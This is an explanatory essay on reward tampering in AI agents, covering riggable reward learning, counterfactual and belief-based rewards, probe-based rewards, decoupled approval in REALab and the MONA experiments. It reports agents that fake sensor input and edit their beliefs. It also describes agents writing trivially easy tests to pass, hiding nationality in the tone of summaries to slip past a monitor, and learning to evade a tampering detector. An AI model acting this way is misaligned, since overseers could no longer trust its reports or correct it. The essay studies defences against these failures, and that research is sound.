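P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h).

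The environment then determines which reward function is right, or how likely each one is, and the agent's history is only evidence about the environment.

Armstrong and colleagues give the example of a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker, which is worth 10, or a doctor, which is worth 1. The child adopts the answer as its reward function. If the parents are certain to agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either one reveals the same fact. If the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", it chooses its own reward function by choosing whom to ask. They call this process riggable.

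The process is unriggable but still influenceable if each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. The child cannot shift the expected result, because the chance of "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks. However, the environment alone does not determine the outcome, since if the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the answer depends on which parent the child asks.

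Everitt and colleagues describe uninfluenceable learning as a process whose expected output is the same whatever the agent does. Under Armstrong and colleagues' definitions, this is unriggability, a weaker property, and an agent can still exploit an unriggable process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its reward function favours the side it plays. Before the toss, the agent can swap which reward function goes with which side. Each function remains equally likely, but the agent is now rewarded for losing, which is much easier than winning.

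Riggable processes can lead to worse choices. Suppose that asking the mother costs 1 point under both reward functions. The child still asks her and earns 10 − 1 = 9 as a banker, because asking the father would make it a doctor, which earns only 1. Whichever career is right, asking the father would have been better according to that career's reward function. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an optimal agent never accepts such a certain loss under an unriggable process, but that every riggable process has a relabelling of the reward functions under which the agent does.

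Even an uninfluenceable process restricts only how the agent arrives at its reward function, not what the function rewards. A process that always returns "count the user's smiles" is uninfluenceable, but the function it returns rewards the agent for making the user smile in any way it can.

### Learning the intended reward function directly

One way to make learning uninfluenceable is to have the agent maximise the intended reward R(Sₜ; Θᴿ⋆), although it does not know Θᴿ⋆. The user supplies data Dₜ, such as corrections, instructions or demonstrations, and the agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

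P(Θᴿ⋆ | data) ∝ P(Θᴿ⋆) × P(data | Θᴿ⋆, states and actions).

The first factor is the prior, and the second is the likelihood, which says what data a user with given preferences would supply.

As in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the agent can affect the data but not the intended reward function, Θᴿ⋆. Everitt and colleagues conclude that, under versions of the three earlier assumptions, the agent's only reason to influence the data is to make them more informative about Θᴿ⋆, because every path from the data to the reward passes through the agent's later decisions.

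In the gridworld, suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that the designers want diamonds and not rocks, or rocks and not diamonds. Whatever it collects without asking has an expected reward of 0. If it visits a trustworthy user first, it learns whether to collect the one diamond, for a reward of 1 per step, or the two rocks, for a reward of 2. The visit raises its expected reward from 0 to 1.5 per step, so the agent goes to the user as soon as it can.

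This calculation works only if the agent includes future learning in its plans. For each simulated future, it must add the data it would receive, update its beliefs, and only then score that future. If a programmer instead has the agent score every simulated future using its best guess from the data so far, every outcome scores 0, including those that follow a visit, and the agent calculates no benefit from asking. Everitt and colleagues warn that this tempting shortcut produces a TI-ignoring agent.

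An incentive to seek information is usually welcome, but nothing in the objective stops the agent from interrogating the user to get it. Any limit has to come from the reward function, which the agent is still learning.

The likelihood is a harder problem. The agent never observes Θᴿ⋆ or the intended reward, so it cannot learn from experience how the user's data relate to them, and the designers have to specify this relationship. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that the designers want rocks, and the user tells it to collect diamonds. If the likelihood gives the user a 95% chance of stating their preference correctly, the probability of diamonds rises from 10% to

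(0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 68%,

and the agent switches to diamonds. With a 60% chance in place of 95%, the probability rises only to about 14%, and the agent goes on collecting rocks. Ignoring the user is right if the user really is that unreliable. If the designers have underestimated the user, the agent ignores a valid correction.

Designers can derive a likelihood by assuming that the user acts more or less rationally to complete the task. But data the agent has corrupted may not fit this assumption, so the agent may draw the wrong conclusions from them.

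### The counterfactual reward function

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate another approach with an envelope. An agent that must maximise the reward function someone put in the envelope an hour ago cannot influence that function, but an agent that must maximise whatever the envelope will contain in an hour can write the contents itself. A third option is for the agent to maximise what the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still put its own message in the envelope, but doing so does not change what would have been there otherwise.

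*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) applies this idea to switching between two reward functions. Suppose the agent gets R₀ if an event X happens, such as a user pressing a button, and R₁ otherwise. An agent that can influence X may press the button itself. The paper replaces X with an event Y, which is that X would have happened if the agent had always followed a default policy. The new reward is

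I_Y R₀ + (1 − I_Y) R₁,

where I_Y is the probability of Y given the agent's history. The paper proves that the agent cannot rig Y.

Everitt and colleagues represent the general design with a twin network, a diagram that contains two versions of the same world. In the actual version, the agent's actions Aₜ lead to states Sₜ and reward functions Θᴿₜ. In the hypothetical version, a fixed policy π_safe chooses the actions, which lead to states S̃ₜ and reward functions Θ̃ᴿₜ. Both versions share the initial state and the designers' intended reward function. The agent's reward combines an actual state with a hypothetical function:

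Rₜ = R(Sₜ; Θ̃ᴿₜ).

No causal path leads from the agent's actual actions to the hypothetical reward function Θ̃ᴿₜ. The agent may still have an incentive to influence the actual reward function, but only to make it more informative about the hypothetical one. The safe policy should interfere with the user as little as possible, so that the hypothetical function reflects what the user wants when nobody is manipulating them.

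To evaluate a plan, the agent first predicts the states and reward-function updates that the plan would produce. From these it infers what the user wants and estimates which updates the user would have made under π_safe. It then scores the states predicted under the plan with the reward functions that would have resulted from those hypothetical updates.

Armstrong and colleagues tested a counterfactual agent in a small grid version of the career example. The agent loses 0.1 reward for each turn it moves. The money is worth 10 to a banker, the stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor, and the father stands closer than the mother. Under the safe policy, the agent walks to the mother, so her answer counts as correct. A standard agent adopts the answer of the first parent it asks, and if it asks neither, it gives each reward function equal weight.

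| Parents' answers | Standard agent's own estimate | Standard agent by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent, each answer equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same, either answer equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent walks to the mother to hear an answer it could already predict, because its reward function is set only when it hears the answer. In the second, it avoids both parents and takes the money, since asking would lead it to become a doctor. In the third, it asks the father because he is closer. The counterfactual agent does better partly because the test measures success by the answer that agent's safe policy would obtain. If the father had better judgement, the counterfactual agent would be following the wrong parent.

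The safe policy can also lead the agent to ignore a valid correction. Suppose a cleaning robot scratches the floor and its owner adds a penalty for scratches. Under a safe policy of waiting next to the owner, the robot would not have scratched the floor, so the owner would not have added the penalty. The hypothetical reward function therefore lacks the penalty, unless the robot treats the correction as evidence of what the owner would have asked for anyway.

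Everitt and colleagues argue that the counterfactual approach avoids the need to specify a likelihood, because the agent can learn how users update the running reward function by observing their updates. This requires users to make updates in the same way in the actual and counterfactual worlds. The advantage is less clear in the paper's pseudo-code, which still infers the intended reward function from a prior and a model of the user's updates. Both learning designs can also require a lot of computation. Direct learning updates the agent's beliefs within every simulated future, and the counterfactual design simulates a second world as well.

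### The designs in the gridworld

The next table shows what an optimal agent of each kind does in the gridworld where the reward function initially favours rocks and visiting the user corrects it.

| Design | The user | The parameter tiles | In the goal area | Intended reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard agent | May visit or avoid | Uses one to make both parameters +1 | 1 diamond, 2 rocks | −1 |
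| Today's function, TI-considering | Avoids | Avoids | 2 rocks | −2 |
| Today's function, TI-ignoring | Passes on the way | Gains nothing from them | 1 diamond | 1 |
| Direct learning | Visits as soon as possible | Gains nothing from them | 1 diamond | 1 |
| Counterfactual function | Need not visit | Gains nothing from them | 1 diamond | 1 |

The TI-considering agent earns less intended reward than the standard agent. It doesn't rewrite its incorrect reward function, but it still tampers by avoiding the user so that the function stays in place.

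Each of the three successful agents depends on favourable conditions. The TI-ignoring agent receives the correction because the user stands on the direct route to the rocks and diamonds, and a detour would take longer with no benefit. If the user stood in a far corner, the agent would have no reason to go there and would collect rocks. The direct learner has to know that the user is trustworthy. The counterfactual agent must already have learned how the user makes corrections, and its safe policy must go to the user. If the safe policy were to stand still, the hypothetical reward function would still reward rocks, and so would the agent's objective.

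Scoring outcomes with the current reward function, and ignoring that the function may change, suits a system whose users can correct it without its help and undo what it did before the correction. If early mistakes would be hard to reverse, a learning design is more attractive because the agent can avoid actions that it might later learn were wrong. Direct learning requires a user model that the designers trust, while the counterfactual design requires a safe policy that would prompt users to give the right corrections.

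### Combining the two approaches

Armstrong and colleagues warn that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable, so designers must settle a great deal in advance. Even a simple instruction like "ask a parent" needs exact definitions of "ask" and "parent".

Everitt and colleagues propose a combination that keeps such modifications possible. The agent plans with today's learning process, just as a current-reward-function agent plans with today's reward function. For each plan, it predicts the data users would supply, runs today's learning process on them, and scores the plan with the resulting reward function. It can therefore prepare for corrections it expects to receive through that process. But it is TI-ignoring about changes to the process itself. It plans as if nobody will replace the process, so it has no reason to prevent or encourage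 a replacement.

This gives the users a fallback if a bad likelihood leads the agent to dismiss valid corrections. They can install a process that always returns the current reward function, which turns the agent into a TI-ignoring current-reward-function agent, and then correct its reward function directly. But an agent that is indifferent to changes in its learning process also has no reason to keep the replacement mechanism working, so the users have to maintain it themselves.

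## Protecting the information the evaluator receives

An agent that scores its plans with its current reward function gains nothing by rewriting that function, but it can still gain by faking the function's input. In the gridworld for input tampering, the agent in effect tapes pictures of diamonds to its own camera, and the reward function counts them as diamonds. In Everitt and Hutter's other hypothetical cases, a surveillance agent rewarded for low crime could short-circuit its cameras so that no crime appears, and a factory robot could put up coloured tape that makes its reward function classify an unfinished job as done.

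Ring and Orseau's delusion box is the general case of observation tampering, because it lets the agent replace any observation with any other. A reward computed from the latest observation then no longer depends on the task. Designers could instead compute the reward from the whole history of actions and observations, or from what the agent believes about the world.

### Rewarding the whole history

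A history-based reward function takes as input every action and observation so far, which makes some faked observations easier to detect. If a robot turns its camera and the room stays in the same place in the image, there is probably a picture on the lens. Such rules can also raise false alarms, since a box that the robot carries stays in the same place in the image too.

Everitt and colleagues show that a history-based reward function that avoids input tampering exists whenever some deterministic policy reliably does the task. A deterministic policy π always chooses the same action after the same history, so the reward function can check each past action against it:

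Rₜ = 1 if Aᵢ = π(O₁, A₁, …, Oᵢ) for every i < t, and 0 otherwise.

In the gridworld, this function would give reward only if the agent steps up, steps right and then stops, which is the best way to collect the diamond. The agent would stop receiving reward if it detoured to the tile that adds fake diamonds.

The proof gives little practical help because the designers must already know the policy, in which case they could program the agent to follow it. They usually want a function that detects when the task is finished, so that the agent can find an efficient way of doing it. The proof does not show how to write such a function so that the agent cannot fool it. There may also be no reliable policy if the environment is random or unknown and the observations reveal too little about the task.

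A history-based reward function cannot prevent the agent from replacing it either. Once the agent has installed a new reward function, the old one can no longer reduce the agent's reward, so designers still need one of the objectives that remove the incentive to rewrite the reward function.

### Rewarding what the agent believes

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Bill Hibbard proposes computing utility from the agent's learned model of the world. He took the idea from how he himself thinks. He could judge that his dogs were content while they were out of sight, and watching a film did not change his view of the real world.

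Everitt and colleagues express the proposal with belief states. A predictive model forecasts the agent's future observations, and a belief state Bₜ summarises whatever in the history is relevant to that forecast:

P(future observations | history, π) = P(future observations | Bₜ, π).

The belief state may be a list of probabilities for the possible hidden states, or the internal state of a neural network. The reward is R(Bₜ; Θᴿ), so observations affect it only by changing what the agent believes.

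In an invented example, a cleaning robot thinks there is a 10% chance that a room is tidy. Cleaning would make it tidy with probability 0.9. If the reward is 1 whenever the latest image shows a tidy room, cleaning earns 0.9 on average and taping a picture to the lens earns 1. Now suppose the reward is the probability that the robot assigns to the room being tidy. Cleaning still earns 0.9. But the robot knows that it would see the picture whether or not the room was tidy, so Bayes' rule leaves its belief where it was:

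(0.1 × 1) / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.1.

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) compares this kind of self-deception to looking for milk in a fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes.

A belief state cannot contain more information than the history it summarises, so a history-based reward can capture any task that a belief-based one can. The advantage of a belief-based reward is convenience, because the agent has already interpreted a long history.

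### When the agent's model changes

A belief-based reward function depends on how the agent represents its beliefs. Everitt and colleagues give an example with two possible states. One predictive model represents 90% confidence in state 1 as (0.9, 0.1), while another represents it as (0.1, 0.9). Suppose state 1 is a tidy room and a robot's reward is the first number. If the robot switches from the first model to the second, being 90% sure the room is tidy earns it 0.1 instead of 0.9, and it can now earn more by making a mess. Tampering could cause such a switch, but so could ordinary further training.

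An agent that plans for changes in its own goals has a reason to preserve its predictive model. This incentive follows the path A₁ → Θᴾᴹ₂ → A₂ → B₃ → R₃, where Θᴾᴹ₂ is the model the agent will use at the next step. The agent may therefore resist retraining unless the designers adjust the reward function to match the new model.

An agent that ignores such changes when it plans has no reason to influence the model, provided that:

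- the reward function stays fixed;
- the predictive model is private, so that neither it nor its belief states affect the task except through the agent's actions;
- the agent uses today's model to work out its later beliefs and actions;
- the agent plans as if later models will not give it any information about the world.

As with a private reward function, the privacy condition fails if overseers can read the agent's beliefs and act on them. Even when all four conditions hold, the agent has no reason to keep the model and the reward function compatible, so the designers have to ensure compatibility whenever they retrain the model.

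### Reading the right belief

An agent that leaves its model alone can still exploit a reward function that misreads it. The robot has beliefs about its camera as well as about the room, and the reward function may respond to the wrong ones. Everitt and Hutter divide the state of the world into an inner state š, such as the condition of the room, and a delusion d, which describes any interference with the sensors. If utility depends only on š, the value of an action a is

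V(a) = Σ B(š | a) u(š),

where the sum runs over the inner states and B(š | a) is the probability the agent assigns to š after taking a. The delusion has dropped out, so faking the sensor readings cannot by itself raise the value. If the delusion can change the utility by at most ε compared with an honest sensor, faking gains at most ε. But a utility function that responds to what the sensor will report rewards delusion as strongly as an ordinary reward does.

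Designers could easily train the wrong function by accident. If the camera lens was clean in every training example, "the room is tidy" and "the camera shows a tidy room" fit the data equally well. The training data therefore needs to include examples where the two differ.

Reading beliefs is harder when they are the internal activations of a neural network. Researchers usually train a probe, a small function that predicts some fact about the world from those activations. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) explains that researchers keep probes simple to avoid trivial results, and change the activations to check that they affect the output. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes this check for a network that predicts legal moves in a board game. Researchers alter the network's internal record of the board but not the list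 of moves it was given. If its predictions shift to fit the altered board, the network uses that record.

The same network often represents a square as "mine" or "theirs" instead of "black" or "white". A reward function that treated "mine" as "black" would be wrong whenever it was white's turn, much like one that reads (0.1, 0.9) in the wrong order.

Developers already train language models with rewards of this general kind. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses probe readings as the reward for reducing false statements, on the grounds that they track the model's beliefs well. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of taking such readings. A probe can read the model in training, whose activations change as it learns, or a frozen copy of the original model that processes the same text. In experiments on harmful content,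 rewards from a frozen copy led to less harmful output than rewards from continually updated probes, at the same level of usefulness, and left the trained model's own activations easier to read.

Freezing the copy prevents the encoding from changing under the reward function. But the readings then reflect the copy's interpretation of the text, which may differ from what the trained model believes. This makes the frozen copy more like a separate evaluator than like Hibbard's proposal. Training against a probe can also teach a model to evade it.

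### A rule that does not require reading beliefs

Everitt and Hutter propose a different safeguard for agents whose beliefs the designers cannot interpret. Their agent infers its goal from the rewards it observes. In one example, a chess agent thinks there is a two-thirds chance that a loss is worth −1 and a one-third chance that it is worth 1. A neutral position is worth 0 either way. The agent could lose on purpose and set its sensor to report 1. It would then treat that reading as proof that it was meant to lose, so it values this plan at 1.

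An honest sensor would report 1 after a loss with probability only one third, whereas the agent is certain that its altered sensor will. The proposed rule allows an action only if the rewards the agent predicts match those implied by its current beliefs about the goal. Under this rule, losing is worth

⅔ × (−1) + ⅓ × 1 = −⅓,

and the agent prefers the neutral position. To apply the rule, designers need to query the agent's probabilities but not to decode its internal states.

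In a toy model with 20 states, a standard agent always chose a state with a faked maximum reward. Under most settings, the rule allowed the other agent to choose only states where the reward was not faked. The result covers a single action and requires the two sets of probabilities to agree whenever the sensor is accurate. Everitt and Hutter sketch ways to achieve this agreement but do not solve the general problem.

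### Observations have to reveal progress

A belief-based reward can encourage the task only if the agent's observations sometimes show how the task is going. If the robot could never remove the tape and had no other sensor, training a model to predict observations would not reward it for tracking the real room. The gridworld avoids this problem because adding a fifth fake clears the view, so the positions of the real diamonds still help predict what the agent may see later.

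The reward function can also encourage the agent to check its work. In the cleaning example, the robot expects a reward of 0.9 after cleaning whether or not it checks. Suppose instead that it earns 1 if it is at least 95% sure that the room is tidy, and 0 otherwise. If it cleans without checking, or covers the lens after cleaning, it is only 90% sure and earns nothing. If it cleans and then takes a clear look, it finds a tidy room 90% of the time and earns 0.9 on average.

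Hibbard gives an example in which the agent can observe a switch and earns 1 each time it correctly predicts the next setting. The switch takes a new random setting every fourth step. An agent that watches the switch is right on three steps out of four and guesses on the other, so it averages 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. With a delusion box permanently on, it averages 0.5. The agent needs only one observation with the box off after each change, though, so it could leave the box on for the rest of the cycle without lowering its average.

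In Hibbard's other example, the agent earns utility by matching a variable that it never observes and has to infer from two others. The variables follow a repeating sequence that has a 1% chance of breaking at each step, so the agent has to keep watching. If the sequence never broke, an agent that had learned it could stop watching without losing utility.

Hibbard acknowledges that these are examples and not a general proof. The designers also have to describe what they want before they know what model the agent will learn. A description such as "John Smith is healthy" may match nothing in that model, and the agent then fails or has to keep learning until it finds a match.

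### Tampering with the belief itself

An agent whose beliefs determine its reward may gain by corrupting them. *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) describes a cleaning agent that stores its belief in memory and can edit that memory. The agent could write in whichever belief earns the most reward, or replace the routine that updates its beliefs with one that always returns that belief.

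This argument drops the usual assumption that an agent is separate from its environment and can affect its own workings only through what it observes. Everitt and colleagues partly drop it too, by allowing actions to change the predictive model. The crucial difference is that Majha and colleagues' agent scores its plans by the reward for whatever belief it will hold later, whereas Everitt and colleagues' agent scores them using the belief that its current model would form. The table applies three kinds of reward to the cleaning robot.

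| Robot's choice | Reward from the latest image | Reward from the belief in memory | Reward from the belief today's model would form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the room | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Tape a picture to the lens | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Edit the belief in memory | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

Today's model predicts that the room will still be untidy after the edit, so the edit adds no reward. This protection depends on how the designers implement the reward. If they train the robot on rewards computed at each step from whatever is in its memory, they are using the setup in the middle column, and the robot can learn to edit its belief.

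Majha and colleagues tested tampering with rewards and observations in small gridworlds, and agents that planned far enough ahead consistently tampered with both. They did not test tampering with beliefs, and they say it is unclear whether an agent that updates its beliefs perfectly by Bayes' rule could corrupt those beliefs at all.

### Noticing that the reward has failed

Since the agent also uses its belief state to predict observations, a corrupted belief tends to produce bad predictions. If the cleaning robot has edited its memory to say that the room is certainly tidy, it will predict images of a tidy room and then see dirt. Designers can also record the beliefs that earn high rewards and compare them with the results of later inspections. For example, if the reward function receives a belief with at least 95% confidence that the room is tidy on 200 occasions, inspectors should find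 a mess about 10 times at most. Finding one 60 times would be a clear sign of failure.

The agent's predictions help locate the fault. If it correctly predicted what the inspectors would find, its beliefs were accurate and the reward function evaluated them incorrectly. If its predictions were wrong too, the predictive model is corrupt or poorly trained.

When the reward comes from a probe, designers can also use fresh labelled examples to fit a new probe to the trained model. If the new probe works where the old one fails, the model still represents the concept but has changed how it encodes it. Fel and colleagues found that new linear probes recovered the concept in most of their settings. The original probe stayed largely reliable unless training directly adjusted the model's activations to change the probe's score.

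Hibbard suggests using prediction accuracy during operation as well. The agent would start pursuing its utility function only once its model predicted well, and could alternate between pursuing utility and learning, depending on how accurate its predictions were.

All these comparisons depend on observations that the agent has not faked. If the tape is still on the lens, a robot that wrongly believes the room is tidy will predict every later image correctly. Designers should also be wary of rewarding prediction accuracy. Ring and Orseau argue that an agent rewarded for predicting its next observation would use the delusion box too, because the box can make every observation the same.

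## Collecting feedback that the judged action cannot alter

Designs that protect a reward function or its input mostly assume an agent that plans with an explicit model of the world. Many systems learn without such a model, by trying actions and repeating those that score well. For these systems, designers can change which action each piece of feedback trains, so that corrupting the feedback that arrives with an action does not reinforce that action.

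### Rating one action while executing another

In 2020 Uesato and colleagues proposed a method called decoupled approval. The supervisor's approval is a rating of how good an action would be overall, including its later consequences. Since the rating already covers the future, the agent learns to pick the action with the highest expected approval in its current state and ignores all later ratings, which is known as myopic optimisation. Each training step has four parts:

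1. The agent draws an action from its policy and executes it.
2. It independently draws another action, the query, from the same policy, and does not execute it.
3. The supervisor rates the query. The executed action may already have corrupted this rating by the time the agent receives it.
4. The learning algorithm adjusts the probability of the query according to the rating.

Ordinary approval training collects feedback on the same action it executes. In the decoupled version, the executed action A can still corrupt the rating F̃ through the path A → S′ → F̃, where S′ is the next state. But training applies that rating to the query action K, and no directed path runs from K through S′ to F̃.

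Uesato and colleagues compare decoupling with having a supervisor rate every proposed action before the agent carries it out. A proposal to tamper cannot corrupt its own rating, because the agent has not yet acted on it. But the agent would have to wait for a person at every step, which decoupling avoids.

In a hypothetical example, a coding agent can either work or tamper with the program that delivers its ratings. The supervisor's true approval is 0.8 for working and 0.2 for tampering, but any rating given while the agent is tampering arrives as 1. Under ordinary training, tampering therefore earns 1 and working earns 0.8, so the agent learns to tamper.

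With decoupled training, queries about working and queries about tampering are equally likely to occur while the ratings are corrupted. If the agent tampers on half its steps, working scores 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.9 on average and tampering scores 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6, so training makes working more likely.

### Frequent and lasting corruption

The advantage of working shrinks as the agent tampers more often. If it tampers on a fraction p of its steps, the gap between the two scores is 0.6 × (1 − p).

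| Steps on which the agent tampers | Score for working | Score for tampering | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 90% | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.06 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The gap never changes sign, so training never favours tampering. But when an agent already tampers on 99% of its steps, the gap is only 0.006, which noisy ratings could easily hide. It is therefore best to start decoupled training while tampering is still rare.

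Tampering weakens the signal further if its effects last. Suppose each act of tampering also corrupts the ratings on the next step. If the agent tampers half the time, only a quarter of the ratings are genuine, and the scores become 0.95 for working and 0.80 for tampering. If the effect is permanent, every rating after the first act of tampering is 1, so the agent has no reason to tamper again and learns nothing more about the task.

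The formal guarantee instead covers additive corruption, in which the state adds the same amount to every rating, as the flattered user's mood did in the earlier example. The gap then stays at 0.6 however often the agent tampers. Uesato and colleagues prove the guarantee for policy gradients, which are algorithms that adjust action probabilities directly. Because these probabilities must sum to 1, adding the same expected bonus to every query leaves the expected update the same as it would be with uncorrupted ratings. This holds even when the corruption lasts, as long as it affects all queries equally.

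Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandising actions, which specifically raise their own ratings. Suppose tampering makes the supervisor rate tampering at 1 but leaves the rating of working at 0.8. If the agent tampers on a fraction p of its steps, tampering scores 0.2 + 0.8p, which exceeds 0.8 when p is above three quarters. Training encourages tampering above that threshold and discourages it below. Uesato and colleagues suspect the method would usually still work if such actions are rare enough at the start, but they do not prove it.

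Decoupling also leaves the agent's incentive to copy a mistaken supervisor in place.

### Tampering without a causal path

Uesato and colleagues found that decoupling can fail even when the query has no causal effect on the corruption. They tested their Q-learning version, which usually picks the action with the highest estimated approval, on a problem with two actions. The desired action has a true approval of 1, while the corrupting action has a true approval of 0 but adds 10 to any rating received.

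While the agent prefers the corrupting action, it usually both executes and queries that action, so most queries about corruption coincide with the bonus of 10. When the agent switches to the desired action, it queries that action mostly when the bonus is absent, so the estimate for the desired action falls and the agent switches back. The policy is a common cause of the query and the executed action, so the two become correlated as the policy changes during training.

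The remedy is to scale each update in inverse proportion to the probability of the query, so that actions the agent rarely queries get larger updates. The estimates favoured the desired action on more than 80% of steps in 98 of 100 runs with this correction, in 15 without it, and in none with ordinary approval training.

An analyst can draw only limited conclusions from a causal influence diagram, because the graphical test assumes an agent that maximises a known objective. The test correctly shows that a query cannot affect the corruption, but two learning rules given the same feedback can still lead to opposite behaviour. The analyst therefore also has to check the learning rule.

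### The REALab experiments

Uesato and colleagues tested decoupled approval in REALab, the simulated platform that stores feedback as the distance between two movable blocks. In the main task, small apples in a large room are worth 1 each. A large apple worth 10 lies behind a door, which opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small apples first.

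The experimenters counted an episode as tampering if the agent's observed rating or reward ever differed from the true one by more than 10. Kumar and colleagues note that this measure cannot distinguish deliberate tampering from accidentally bumping into a block. They recommend comparing each agent with a baseline, which here was an agent that received its true reward through a secure channel and so had nothing to gain by moving the blocks.

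| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|
| Secure reward (baseline) | 6% | 14.8 |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Ordinary approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning, uncorrected | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning, corrected | 12% | 11.9 |
| Ordinary approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
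| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |

Decoupling with policy gradients brought tampering down to the baseline rate, but most of the improvement over standard reinforcement learning came with switching to myopic approval, before any decoupling. The agents with ordinary approval had no reason to look for blocks, so they collected apples as intended until their route took them close to a block, and then they picked it up or threw it.

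How much decoupling adds therefore depends on how close opportunities to tamper are to what the agent normally does in the task. A coding agent that can run any command is in effect always next to the blocks, since its next command could be one that tampers with the feedback.

The detector caught every tampering episode when tested on a standard agent it had not seen before. But an agent that trained against the detector learned to turn back and forth between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

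These results came from two training runs per agent in a simple world. The approval ratings came from a network that had already learned the task from secure rewards. Designers would not have such rewards if every feedback channel were open to tampering. A human supervisor would also find decoupled ratings harder to give, because they concern actions whose results nobody sees.

### Cutting the links to later steps

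Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, brought myopic approval to language models. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, the agent maximises

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a),

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without observing what the action leads to. The training algorithm does not pass any later reward back to earlier actions.

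Ordinary reinforcement learning does pass later rewards back. An early action aᵢ can then earn reward at a later step j through the path

aᵢ → sᵢ → sᵢ₊₁ → … → sⱼ → rⱼ,

where sᵢ is the state that the action produces. The agent may therefore have an incentive to control every later state and reward. Under MONA, the later rewards are no longer utility nodes for the decision aᵢ. Farquhar and colleagues apply the graphical test for instrumental control incentives and find that the only ones left are on sᵢ, rᴵᵢ and rᴬᵢ. The agent can still affect later steps, but it gains nothing from doing so.

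The coding experiment had two steps. The agent, a language model called Gemini 1.5 Flash, first turned a written problem into ten tests, and another model rated whether the tests were valid and correct. The agent then wrote the code and earned reward for the share of its own tests that the code passed. The test rating counted for a tenth as much as the reward for the code.

Under ordinary training, the agent can raise its reward by writing tests that are correct but too easy. As an invented example, suppose the rater gives thorough tests 0.9 and easy ones 0.7, these ratings are weighted by 0.1, and the agent's code would pass 60% of the thorough tests and all the easy ones. Ordinary training adds the weighted rating to the pass rate, so the easy tests score higher (0.07 + 1 = 1.07) than the thorough ones (0.09 + 0.6 = 0.69). MONA uses only the weighted rating when it trains the first step,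 so the thorough tests score higher (0.09 against 0.07).

Across ten runs of each method, the ordinary agent learned to write tests that all had the same correct output, followed by code that did little more than return it. It earned more observed reward than the MONA agent but did worse on a separate set of high-quality tests. Both methods used the same ratings, and both agents tried the easy-test strategy during training.

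The result depends on the rater preferring thorough tests at least slightly. Filan (2025), in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, objected to Lindner, one of MONA's developers, that if the rating covered only correctness, easy tests would score as well as thorough ones and be easier to write. Lindner replied that the rating model probably favours comprehensive tests even though its instructions mention only correctness, much as a person would find ten near-identical tests odd. The team did not try a rating based only on correctness. MONA therefore requires the preparation for the trick to look worse to the overseer than honest work, even if the overseer does not recognise the trick.

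### Hidden information and a blocked camera

In another experiment, Farquhar and colleagues gave the agent synthetic loan applications in which the applicant's nationality predicted the right decision every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The agent first summarised an application, with a penalty for mentioning nationality, and then accepted or rejected the loan using only the summary.

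The ordinary agent scored almost perfectly, although the monitor found practically no mention of nationality. The agent had hidden this information in the tone of its summaries. For a Welsh applicant with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it described the debt-to-income ratio as very low. For an English applicant with the same finances, it warned of an extremely low margin. When the experimenters changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply and the MONA agent's stayed the same. In *MONA*, a blog post on the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah put the MONA agent's accuracy at 70%, the level possible without nationality.

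The experimenters suspect that the ordinary agent hid nationality because the original model already avoided the subject, not because of the penalty. In one run, they accidentally reversed the penalty, so that the agent earned reward for mentioning nationality, and it still hid the information. The later reward did teach the agent to pass the information on to its own next step, and MONA prevented this.

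The third experiment used a small grid called Camera Dropbox. The agent should push one box into a hole, after which a camera ends the episode. If the agent first pushes a box in front of the camera, it can get both boxes into the hole and collect the reward twice. With a neural-network agent, ordinary training led to this trick in 91.5% of cases and to the intended behaviour in 7.7%. MONA led to the trick in 0.0% of cases and to the intended behaviour in 99.9%.

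The grid result is weaker evidence than the percentages make it seem, because the experimenters calculated the approval from a policy that already did the task properly. However, they also started one training run from a policy that blocked the camera, and training with MONA removed that behavior.

### Keeping outcomes out of the approval

MONA loses its advantage if the approval depends on the action's consequences. In a variant of the loan experiment, a frozen copy of the model read each summary and made the decision, and the result served as the approval. The agent could no longer coordinate with its later self, but it still learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary, and the frozen model responded to it. Farquhar and colleagues describe this set-up as conceptually related to decoupled approval. Unlike in decoupled approval, however, the approval here depends on the consequences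 of the same action that it trains.

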